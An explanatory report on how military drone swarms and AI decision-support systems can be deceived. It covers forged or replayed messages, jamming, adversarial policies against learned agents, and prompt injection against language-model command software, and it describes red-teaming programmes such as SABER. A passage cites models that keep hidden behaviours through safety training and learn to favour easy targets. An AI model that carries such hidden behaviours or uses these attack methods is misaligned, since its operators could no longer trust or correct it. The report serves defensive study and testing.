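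Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. B and C can show each other the orders A signed. If those orders conflict, both know that A is the liar and take the same default action. The honest drones can then agree no matter how many drones lie, provided they can reach one another without relying on liars to pass on messages.

Drones can follow an agreement protocol perfectly and still agree on false information. If a captured scout signs a report of a target that does not exist, the protocol ensures only that every drone accepts the same false target. Lamport and colleagues recommend using separate sources for important inputs, such as several radars in a missile defence system.

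### Enough links in the right places

Filtered averaging needs far fewer resources than the original voting method because each drone uses only its neighbours' reports. However, it requires a well-connected network, and LeBlanc and colleagues showed that the usual measure of connectivity, the number of members an opponent must remove to split the network, is misleading.

One example network has eight members, which could be two groups of four drones. Every drone hears the other three in its own group and two in the other group. An opponent would have to remove at least five drones to split this network. Suppose one group holds a heading of 20 degrees, the other holds 60, and each drone's filter allows for two drones sending false reports. Each drone in the first group receives two reports of 60, treats them as extremes and discards both. The second group does the same with the reports of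 20. As a result, the two groups never agree, even though no drone is sending false reports.

The condition that does work is called (r,s)-robustness. It requires that, for any two groups of drones with no member in common, either every drone in one of the groups receives messages from at least r drones outside its own group, or at least s drones across the two groups do. If each drone that sends false values sends the same one to all its recipients, filtered averaging is certain to work exactly when the network meets this condition with both r and s at least F + 1.

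A drone can send different lies to different neighbours over direct links, but this is harder over radio broadcasts. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a sufficient condition for tolerating up to F such liars, which is that in any two separate groups, at least one drone hears at least 2F + 1 drones outside its own group. Even if every drone hears every other, a swarm needs at least five drones to meet this condition for one liar and nine for two.

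Swarms flying in thin formations can fall far short of the connectivity needed to filter out false messages. In a line, each drone receives messages from at most two neighbours. If one reports a value higher than the drone's own and the other a lower one, a filter set to tolerate one false sender discards both, leaving the drone with no information from its neighbours. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes this demanding requirement as the trade-off for a rule simple enough to compute.

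Checking the condition is also hard. Ten drones can form about 28,500 pairs of separate groups, which a computer can check quickly, but 30 can form about 100 trillion. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the problem is coNP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the network grows. The links also change whenever the drones move. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) says this difficulty makes the condition hard to build into robot teams. Designers can instead keep to formations they have already proved robust, but this limits where the drones can fly.

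### Valid keys, invented members and old messages

Ranganathan and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot insert false positions into a swarm's radio links, because cryptography generally protects them. That is reasonable for an attacker outside the swarm, but a captured drone may still hold valid keys, and its neighbours will accept any message it signs with them. If every drone has its own key, the others can exclude a captured one without changing everybody's keys, but they first need a warning that it has been compromised, and jamming can block that warning.

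In a Sybil attack, one attacker invents several identities. If the captured drone in the averaging example could pose as three members, its neighbours would receive the value 100 three times. A filter set to handle one false member would discard only one of these, and a drone holding 10 would move to 46.2. A fixed list of members, each with its own key, prevents this as long as the attacker holds only one drone's key. A swarm that accepts replacements or allied drones in flight needs another way to decide which drones belong.

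In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The signature is still valid because the text hasn't changed, but the information is out of date. Time stamps or message counters let the receiver reject old messages. A time stamp check must allow for normal radio delays, so a very recent recording may still pass unless the receiver also checks a message counter.

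False reports of targets can draw drones away from other work even if the swarm checks each one. Suppose a swarm of 12 sends two drones to inspect every reported target, and each inspection takes two minutes. One false report a minute would keep four drones busy, a third of the swarm. A false report that a target has already been destroyed could lead the swarm to leave a real target alone. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Swarm Oracle* that reports of things that do not exist could fill every slot for pending decisions and stop a swarm from deciding anything. They suggest rejecting reports that stay unconfirmed for too long, though a short time limit would also discard real targets that are hard to find.

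### Tests with lying robots

Several research teams have built resilient swarms around a blockchain, a shared record that every robot keeps a copy of and no member can easily change. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, had 24 real robots estimate how much of a floor was white, where the true answer was 25 percent. A robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate and earned tokens only if the estimate was close enough to the group's, so robots that kept submitting outliers ran out of tokens.

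When nine of the 24 robots always reported zero, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. A plain average would have been wrong by about 9 points. The group took longer to settle as more robots sent false reports. Nine of 24 is above the one-third limit for unsigned messages, but that limit is for protection against every possible false message, and these robots sent only simple ones.

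A more careful liar can defeat such a filter. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated robots that knew the filter rejected anything more than 10 points from the group's estimate and reported about 9 points below it. In a simple model where a third of the robots do this and the rest report 25, the estimate m settles where

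m = (2/3 × 25) + (1/3 × (m − 9)), which gives m = 20.5

The filter never rejects a report, and the group is wrong by 4.5 points.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the public threshold with a vote. Each robot applies its own test and lists the robots it suspects, and the group removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. New robots must supply a set number of valid estimates before they can vote. The researchers started with 12 honest robots and added only Byzantine ones, including two for each robot removed.

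With a probation of ten estimates, the share of Byzantine robots rose as high as 80 percent but fell below 33 percent after the inflow stopped. With a probation of one, the share reached 100 percent in some periods. The newcomers voted out honest robots, and the blockchain could stall, which prevented further removals. Trials with eight real robots followed a similar pattern, but each setting was run only once. The vote also removed some honest robots, which in a military swarm would mean losing working drones.

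Pacheco and colleagues ran the hardest test, with 12 real robots and up to four attackers. The robots had to agree on the colour of a valuable landmark while attackers lied about the colour, refused to vote, did both, or physically blocked the view. A decision needed more than two thirds of the available voting deposits. A higher threshold would let a third of the group block every decision by staying silent, and a lower one would let a third force a false decision.

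The group never agreed on a wrong answer in 200 trials with real robots, 160 of which included attackers. One or two attackers lengthened the time to agreement by less than half, but three or four lengthened it sharply. In 400 longer simulations with four attackers, the system failed five times, and the attackers ended up with more than 60 percent of the voting tokens. This design can withstand at most four attackers among 12 robots, so one more robot with an ordinary fault could make it fail.

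In the longer simulations, the robots needed an average of 22 reports and 6 minutes to reach their first agreement. After about five agreements, attackers had lost much of their voting weight, and the averages fell to 13 reports and 3.7 minutes. These averages exclude the five failures. At 60 kilometres per hour, a drone would fly 6 kilometres in the time it took to reach the first agreement. Much of the delay came from robots driving to the landmark, so voting alone would be quicker. But the shared record added new entries only about every 10 seconds, and the drone would fly 167 metres in that time.

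Pacheco and colleagues report that the blocks use little bandwidth and that the number of reports grows only in proportion to the number of robots. The method could therefore suit a slow choice, such as which area to search, but not collision avoidance. The attackers in these tests sent false messages, sent nothing or got in the way, but did not jam the radio.

### When jamming cuts the group in two

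A jammer can disrupt a swarm by blocking only some of its radio links. Suppose jamming splits 12 drones into two groups of six, with radio links still working within each group. If the drones in each group repeatedly average their headings, one group might settle on 80 degrees and the other on 100. After flying a kilometre, the groups would be about 350 metres apart, possibly too far to reconnect when the jamming stops.

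Requiring more than two-thirds of the votes prevents the two halves of a split swarm from making conflicting decisions, because neither half can decide anything. In a swarm of 12 drones with equal votes, a decision needs at least nine. If the swarm splits into nine and three, the larger group can continue making decisions as long as all nine take part.

Splitting a swarm also changes the proportion of drones in each group that send false messages. When messages are unsigned, a swarm of ten can withstand three such drones. Jamming could leave all three in a group of six, which can withstand only one. Pacheco and colleagues similarly warn that filtered averaging may fail in a divided network if malicious robots concentrate on particular neighbourhoods.

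The effect of jamming also depends on the swarm's structure. If one drone makes the decisions for all the others, jamming its satellite navigation is likely to disrupt the whole operation, according to Ranganathan and colleagues. A swarm without a leader doesn't have this single point of failure, but in 2023 they considered the effects of jamming only some of its drones unknown.

Members that lose contact have only old information about their neighbours. A neighbour flying at 60 kilometres per hour will be 50 metres from its last known position after three seconds. A drone can estimate its neighbour's current position, but the estimate will be wrong if the neighbour has turned.

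A drone's neighbours also can't tell from silence alone whether somebody has shot it down or jammed the link. Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, list eliminating messages as one of the attacks on coordination between drones. Under a rule like Nemyx's, in which another drone takes over a lost drone's target, jamming could send two drones to one target and none to the next.

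Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact, such as continuing on its last course, circling, returning or landing. An opponent who has seen the same response several times can prepare for it, for example by placing defences along the return route. Varying the response makes it harder to predict, but drones that cannot communicate then have more difficulty avoiding one another.

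These problems may already matter at the front. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), a Ukrainian expert says that Russian drones use mesh links to change their routes in flight. Jamming those links might leave the drones on an older route that defenders can anticipate more easily.

### Following a coloured wing

Russia's V2U drones seem to avoid some of these problems because they reportedly follow one another by wing colour. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia has used V2Us in groups of two to about six. In May 2025, seven V2Us attacked the Ukrainian village of Velykyi Burluk. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, they formed a circle before diving and used the wing colours to stay in formation.

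Sources disagree on how much the V2U relies on radio. The trade site i-HLS, relaying another outlet's account, reports that the drones coordinate by sight without direct radio links. Long War Journal notes that they carry mobile-network and Wi-Fi equipment, which they could presumably use to communicate. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* calls the V2U essentially impossible to jam because it does not need its control link, but this claim is about the link to an operator, not how the drones coordinate with one another.

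Drones that coordinate by sight depend on visibility instead of radio. Smoke, cloud or darkness can hide a wing, and low sun or dirt can change its apparent colour. In a queue of six drones, five must each keep the next one in view. If each has a 95 percent chance of doing so and they fail independently, the whole queue stays intact only 77 percent of the time.

Wing colours also cannot be authenticated, since anyone can copy the paint. To exploit this, an adversary would need a convincing aircraft in the right place during an attack that may last seconds, and there is no public report of anyone trying it. Ordinary mistakes, such as a drone acting before its turn, are more likely. Filtering cannot correct them, because a drone that takes its cue from a single predecessor has no other cue to check it against.

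### Capturing a member or drowning out the link

An attacker needs a member's keys to send believable false messages. The attacker may get them from a captured drone, unless its hardware protects them or they expire before the next flight. The drone can also reveal much of what the attacker needs to know, such as the message format. Delivering the messages is harder, because the false member has to be within radio range of a swarm that still accepts it, and its messages have to arrive before the decision.

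Jamming requires no cryptographic keys and much less knowledge than sending false messages, but the transmitter must be close or powerful enough and cover the frequencies in use. Either attack may visibly change the formation, but a false target report is harder to identify because a drone that leaves the group may have found a real target.

A swarm can keep operating after losing members, so it can treat a suspicious drone as lost and ignore its messages. But the rule for excluding suspects has to be accurate. Even if the opponent destroys no drones, a rule that wrongly excludes 2 percent of the remaining honest drones every minute will exclude about a third of them within 20 minutes.

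## Can learned teamwork and spoken commands be exploited?

When programmers write a swarm's rules by hand, an analyst can work out what a false message will do. Drones can also learn to cooperate by trial and error in simulation, which produces behaviour that nobody wrote down and that an opponent can search for weaknesses. The software that turns one person's instruction into tasks for a fleet is another possible target.

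### How drones learn to work as a team

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a group of simulated drones attempts a mission many times and receives a score, or reward, at each step. Each drone has a policy, a function that turns what it observes into its next action. Training adjusts the policies to make this total as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r is the team's reward at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

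During training, the software can usually draw on information from the whole team. In flight, each drone has only its own observations and must rely on how its teammates usually behave. If a drone's partner always covered the left side in training, the drone may never have learned to look left. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes learned teams brittle, because a partial breakdown in coordination puts the members in situations they rarely met in training.

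### An opponent that never stands up

The founding experiment on this kind of weakness, reported in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), used one-on-one contests between simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had trained the robots for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker to a finish line. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against the runner, which was no longer learning, for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the runner's own training.

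The new blocker won 86 percent of games without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. To find out why, the researchers tested a runner that could not see where the blocker was.

| Games won by the blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Blocker trained to exploit the runner | 86% | 1% |

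Being able to see its opponent helped the runner against a normal opponent but caused nearly all its losses to the attacker. The attacker influenced the runner only through the position of its own body, without altering a sensor or sending a false message.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, so the attacker had to practise against the runner to find odd behaviour that worked. The method was less effective in a wrestling game between four-legged robots than in one between humanoids. The victim observed 15 numbers about its opponent's joints in the four-legged game and 24 in the humanoid game. A drone that receives only a few numbers about an opponent may therefore be harder to exploit than one that observes it in detail.

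### Superhuman Go programs lost too

Strong players can also be exploited, even if the robots were simply poor ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest public program for the board game Go. The adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Most amateurs could beat the adversary, but it defeated KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones.

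The same trick worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. An opponent might likewise need a lot of computing power to find a weakness in a swarm, but only a simple manoeuvre to exploit it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had it practise from positions that showed the attack. The original adversary then never won, but further training raised its win rate to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computing power spent on the defence.
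- The researchers alternated between improving the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A separately trained adversary still won 81 percent of games with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, though it did worse when the defender searched more moves.
- They replaced the type of neural network. The new program lost to the same kind of attack.

Gleave and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. Retraining the runner cut the original blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent, but a newly trained blocker won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. Retraining against a known attack is still worthwhile because it stops that attack and can make the next one harder.

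Both teams of attackers could practise as often as they liked against a fixed copy of the victim. An opponent in war might get such a copy from a captured drone. Practising against real flights would be very slow. At 50 decisions a second, a rate that drone researchers have used, 20 million steps would take more than four and a half days of continuous flying.

### One bad member in a StarCraft team

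Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested an attack on a team of five units in the combat game StarCraft II. The units had learned to fight an equal force and won about 99 percent of their games. The researchers then took control of one unit and trained it to minimise the team's reward, and the team lost all 500 games. That unit usually walked away at the start, hid until its side was nearly beaten, and sometimes lured teammates after it.

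An attacker can also turn the unit against its team without controlling it directly. In the experiment, one model chose the most damaging action, and a second step altered the unit's observations until its own policy selected that action. The team again won no games. The alterations totaled 8.3 on average, across 96 values that each ranged from −1 to 1. This attack required access to the unit's observations and its model's parameters.

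The zero win rate is less striking given that the team won only 3.4 percent of games when the unit simply acted at random. In an even fight, losing one useful member in five may be decisive, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the team could not spare a member than that clever deception was necessary. A larger swarm with drones to spare might do much better.

Later attacks need less access or are harder to notice. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need access to the model's internals. It trains stand-ins to imitate the team, picks the most important member at each moment, and alters only what that member observes.

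In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) attacked teams of agents that had learned to complete a task while obeying safety limits. In a simulated hand-manipulation task, one team of six agents had a reward of 618.7 and a safety cost of zero. When the attackers altered the observations of three agents, the safety cost rose to 21.4 and the reward rose slightly, to 626.6. Random changes of the same maximum size caused no safety cost. A commander who checked only whether the mission was succeeding would not have noticed the attack. The researchers suggest also comparing the software's predicted safety cost with the actual cost.

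The mathematical upper limit on the damage from a single step grows with the square of the number of altered agents, so it is nine times as high for three agents as for one. The measured damage grew more slowly, from 8.3 with one agent to 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. The attackers had full access to the models, and calculating each step took about 0.6 seconds. A drone that makes 50 decisions a second would make 30 in that time, so the attack would need much faster computation to keep up.

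### Can an opponent slowly pull a team apart?

In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Imani and Lan (2026) argue that the greatest danger comes from many small influences that an opponent's AI coordinates, each of which looks like ordinary noise. Slightly false observations change individual drones' estimates of the situation, and delayed messages prevent other drones from correcting those estimates. The drones then make incompatible decisions, especially when they hand over tasks or change plans. If they also learn from the results, they may reinforce the error.

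Suppose two drones take turns watching a road. Because of a delayed message, one plans to leave at 12:00 and the other to arrive at 12:02. Both carry out their plans correctly, but the road is unwatched for two minutes.

The mechanism is plausible, but Imani and Lan support it with a diagram, a table of assumptions and earlier research, not with an experiment or a field case. Zhu and colleagues' results support one part of the argument, that a team can become unsafe while its task performance looks normal. But they do not show that an outside opponent could cause this with radio signals or decoys, or keep adjusting to a swarm's responses during a battle.

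The last step in the argument also depends on whether the drones learn during missions. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it. The enemy cannot trick a frozen model into learning the wrong behaviour, but can practise against it because it does not change. Regular updates that developers test before release would reduce both problems, though the Go results suggest that a weakness can survive several updates.

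### Training for missing teammates and new opponents

Designers can make a team less brittle by disrupting it during training. Lee and colleagues repeatedly divide a team in two, hide the observations that tell one group most about the other, and alter actions to break up the groups' cooperation. In StarCraft, teams trained this way coped better than teams trained with earlier methods, even when some members were missing.

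*UC-PSRO* (2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated drone swarm by cutting links at random during training, so that the drones learn to act on old or purely local information. Across five training runs, this produced the most reliable results of any learned method tested. The swarm's success rate rose as more communication failed, possibly because the drones had learned to do without messages so well that the remaining ones were a distraction. The result may not carry over to jamming, because the training cut each link independently, whereas a real jammer may silence a whole area at once.

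Training against a variety of opponents can help too. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, trained one drone to catch another. Drones that practised only against the latest opponent tended to forget how to handle earlier ones, so the researchers kept the old opponents and chose among them with this probability:

pⱼ = γₛ/N + (1 − γₛ) × cⱼ² / (sum of all c²)

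N is the number of opponents, cⱼ is the share of games the drone fails to win against opponent j, and γₛ, set at 0.7, guarantees some practice against every opponent. If a drone beats three of its four opponents 90 percent of the time and the fourth half the time, it spends about 44 percent of its practice on the fourth and about 19 percent on each of the others.

This method kept earlier skills better than training against the latest opponent alone. The controllers also worked on real drones without further training, in 42 flights with two aircraft of about 40 grams each. The pursuer reached 4.87 metres per second (about 18 kilometres per hour). These flights are good evidence that learned behaviour can carry over from simulation to hardware, and an exploit might carry over too. But they involved one drone against another, with no teammates to mislead. The team attacks by Lin and colleagues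 and Zhu and colleagues were tested in a video game and in simulations of robots and road traffic, where the attacker does not face wind, radio delay or an unknown version of the enemy's software.

### One instruction for a whole fleet

Armed forces want people to be able to command drone swarms in ordinary language. *UAVGENT* (2026) describes one way to do this. An operator might ask a group of drones to track a truck. A language model turns the request into a position for every drone and stores a short summary of what the operator wanted, including whether the drones should hold still, follow something or search. A model then keeps comparing the drones' positions with the summary and corrects any that differ. This catches a drone that strays, but if the language model picked the wrong truck at the start, the summary is wrong too and the check finds nothing to correct.

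In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy opened a $100 million prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software for commanding all kinds of unmanned vehicles. According to DIU (2026), the software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by the vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the warfare group, wanted commanders to state effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why.

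In November the Pentagon said the project was moving ahead, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The project is meant to let one operator control a fleet of different vehicles that weren't designed to work together. Evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each reduced the operator's workload and could connect different vehicles. Neither criterion measures how well the software handles false information. The Pentagon plans to publish results after the competition ends.

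This software joins the two kinds of system that an opponent might manipulate. NextGen Defense reports that it is required to fuse data from across the fleet, as an AI-DSS does, and the same software then sends out the orders. Suppose a forged report puts a missile launcher in a wood, and the operator tells the fleet to search there. Every vehicle receives a genuine order based on false information, and consensus among the drones offers no protection against this. One deceived drone could also add a false sighting to the shared data, which might then lead to an order to the whole fleet. If a language model reads the incoming reports, indirect prompt injection could affect the orders as well.

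### Limits on what the command layer may order

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that defence officials told Bloomberg generative AI should only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI, which joined the competition through a partner, limited its part to functions such as voice control and excluded target selection. Later phases of the competition cover finding and engaging targets. The officials' limit is sensible, but the translation software still decides which truck or wood the operator meant, and even without controlling weapons it can pass the wrong location to the software that does.

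Designers can also restrict the orders themselves. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes TypeFly, which makes a language model write flight plans in a small language of commands such as take off, move, rotate and sense. The restriction also cuts the time to write a plan to less than half a second. Another system, AeroAgent, breaks missions into simple actions that respect no-fly zones and altitude limits.

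*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) tested a separate program that calculates whether a drone can carry out a whole mission written by a language model, given the obstacles on the map, and blocks the mission if not. The tests used simulations and very small real drones. Such a program would block an order to fly through a wall, but not a feasible order to search the wrong wood.

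The command layer is difficult to test because, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out, the same instruction can produce different behaviour on different occasions. A successful rehearsal does not guarantee the same result in action. The software could show the operator the exact area, target and vehicles on a map before anything moves. This would expose many misread instructions, but it would not reveal that a false report had already misled the operator.

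*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) measured the possible drawbacks of defending the command layer. In the simulation, a language model sent drones to collect data from ground sensors. It chose the sensors using reports of each one's stored data, remaining energy and radio link. An attacker altered these numbers to draw the drones towards some sensors and away from others.

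The defence checks where each report came from and whether its values are physically possible. It also compares the reports with the drones' own records. If a sensor held 50 packets of data, a drone collected 20 and at most 10 new ones could have arrived, the sensor could have at most 40 left, so a report of 60 must be false. With the researchers' settings, an attacker who altered only the reported amounts of data could still overstate them by up to 20 percent without being caught once a drone had visited the sensor.

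Without a defence, the drones carried out the attacker's exact plan in 6.6 percent of time slots. Two of the detectors cut this to about 0.1 percent. But whenever they rejected a report, the software used the last accepted one, so the drones acted on old information. Lost data and failed transmissions rose by 79 percent with one detector and 74 percent with the other, compared with no defence. A simpler check, which detected no attacks but corrected schedules that neglected a sensor, reduced the damage from the attack by 37.5 percent.

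If rejections continue, the system switches to an ordinary scheduling program that ignores the suspect reports. This limits what a deceiver can achieve, but an opponent who only wants to slow the fleet could send reports meant to fail the checks.

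## How do armed forces test and protect these systems?

The Pentagon already tests its computer networks against hackers. Whether the same methods can protect an AI decision-support system or a drone swarm depends on how new the dangers are, and two recent analyses disagree about this.

The Atlantic Council argues in a study that military AI creates no new kinds of weakness compared with cyber risks. An armed force that accepts this view would mostly extend its existing practices. In the study's mildest scenario, careful network security and a resilient power supply keep the problems manageable. The Council considers people the most vulnerable part of military AI, and its first recommendation is better training.

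Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that an AI-DSS built on the most capable general-purpose models could fail in ways "qualitatively distinct from conventional software defects". For example, a model may learn during fine-tuning to favour minor targets that are easy to confirm over important ones that are harder to confirm. A security scan would not detect this, because there is no intruder or faulty line of code to find. They also cite research in which hidden behaviours persisted despite standard safety measures, including red-teaming, where testers act as the enemy. On this view, armed forces need new tests, more research and stricter purchasing standards.

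The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker can use a conventional cyberattack to cause a failure specific to AI, for example by breaking into a database to poison a model's training data. Matt Turek, deputy director of a DARPA office, took a middle position in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), saying that AI systems inherit all the weaknesses of ordinary software and also have "unique classes" of their own.

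Testers can confirm that they have fixed an ordinary flaw by repeating the old attack and checking that it fails. With a retrained model, they also have to search for new attacks, as the Go experiments showed.

### Testing for the worst case

An accuracy test measures how a system performs on average, whereas a red team looks for the conditions in which it performs worst. Suppose a drone completes 95 percent of its missions, and an opponent has 50 possible deceptions. Of these, 49 have no effect and one cuts the success rate to 20 percent. If testers choose deceptions at random, the average is

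(49 × 95 + 1 × 20) / 50 = 93.5 percent

An opponent who has found the one effective deception will use it every time, so the relevant figure is 20 percent, even though the drone appears almost immune. A red team can prove that the weakness exists by finding this deception, but if it finds nothing, it has shown only that it could not succeed with its own skills, time and budget.

An operational test also covers more than the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, says testers have focused too much on the model and also need to examine the surroundings, sensors, data links and development process.

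A full test of an AI-DSS should include the staff who use it. In the case of the Chinese ship, testing the chatbot alone would have shown one wrong answer, but not how readily people trusted it and passed it on. A red team could plant a false report in an exercise and measure how far it spreads, how long the staff take to notice it and whether they can trace its source.

The Pentagon's cyber testing has six phases, from understanding the security requirements to a full simulated attack. In his slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) showed that AI security testing had only early versions of the first three. He also noted that the Pentagon had no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams and no test range where those teams could combine physical, digital and electronic attacks.

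### Why a swarm has to fly as a group

Testing each drone separately cannot reveal the failures that SwarmFuzz found, in which one drone received a false position and another crashed. The tool also found more weaknesses in larger, more crowded swarms, so a successful trial with five drones would be weak evidence that fifteen could withstand the same attack in the same space.

The number of possible tests grows quickly. Suppose testers want to give one drone in a swarm of 15 a false position. They can choose any drone, shift its position left or right, start the error at any of 100 seconds and continue it for 1 to 20 whole seconds. That gives 15 × 2 × 100 × 20, or 60,000 cases, for a single route. With two deceived drones, there are 105 possible pairs and four combinations of direction, which makes 840,000 cases even if both errors start and stop together.

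At ten minutes per flight, the 60,000 cases would take more than a year of continuous flying. Testers therefore have to search the cases in simulation and fly only the most dangerous ones. A short series of successful flights is weak evidence of reliability, because a swarm that fails one mission in ten still has about a 4 percent chance of completing 30 in a row. That calculation assumes ordinary conditions rather than an opponent who picks the worst moment to attack.

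### GARD and SABER

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) was DARPA's first large programme on the problem. According to DARPA's *GARD*, most defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures with little relevance to security. The programme aimed to explain why models are vulnerable, develop broader defences and test them in realistic scenarios.

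GARD's most visible results are public tools. Armory is a virtual platform where researchers can test different defences against the same attacks, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox helps developers attack and defend their own models. The programme also produced a set of images for studying printed patterns, and deliberately simple defences for evaluators to practise on. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The agency requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was ending.

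Turek called the defences state of the art but gave no figures for how well they protect a military system. Armory makes comparisons between defences fairer, but a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against one designed to defeat it.

DARPA's SABER programme moves the testing outdoors because researchers had demonstrated most attacks only in laboratories, according to the agency's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). SABER is building a red team that combines physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the AI itself. The 24-month plan starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of exercises with a self-driving ground vehicle and nine with a drone.

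The team tries to slow the vehicle down and to make the drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. Bastian's slides score the red team with

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ_cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the three θ values are weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, an attack halves the vehicle's speed, and T and C are both 0.5. Then R is 1 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 2.

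If the team later achieves the same slowdown in half the time and at half the cost, R rises to 2.5. This 25 percent improvement exceeds the 20 percent target for the third of the four experiments in each exercise. R can therefore rise because the red team has become more efficient, even if it hasn't found a more serious weakness. P alone is more useful to somebody deciding whether to field the vehicle.

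DARPA's SABER program puts its red team in a position closer to a real attacker's than most published experiments do. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the team will receive different amounts of information, from a complete view of the system to very little. It must also gain access to the system's inputs and consider several sensors. But the team can learn from each assessment before the next, while an enemy may never find out whether an attack worked.

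SABER's main exercises include neither an AI-DSS nor a swarm. DARPA told applicants to assume that the machines operate independently, though it left open experiments with groups. It excluded language models and other generative AI. The programme also looks for vulnerabilities without developing defences, although the red team will share its findings with the people who run the systems.

In February 2026, BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the 24 months began then, the vehicle exercises would end in early 2027 and the drone exercises late that year. No exercise results were public by early December 2026. Many may stay secret because the programme is classified and DARPA must approve any publication. DARPA's *SABER* page describes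 the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown.

### The rules and their gaps

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes Senator Ruben Gallego's summary of its safeguards, which include limits on where a weapon operates, a way to stop it, and suitable robustness to adversarial manipulation.

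This directive covers an armed swarm that selects its own targets but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not an AI-DSS that recommends targets to a person. They reject the assumption behind this gap, that such software leaves human judgment intact, and evidence on automation bias supports them. AI-DSS may still undergo testing, but this directive does not require the Pentagon to show that they can withstand manipulation.

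On 5 June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The update could close the gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The update could also weaken existing safeguards. Gallego (2026) asked in a letter to the defense secretary how the Pentagon would manage the risks of any revision that shortened testing.

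NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting guidance from April 2026 that envisions AI starting actions while people monitor them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If practice follows the guidance, though, a manipulated recommendation that now needs a person's approval would go ahead unless someone noticed it and intervened.

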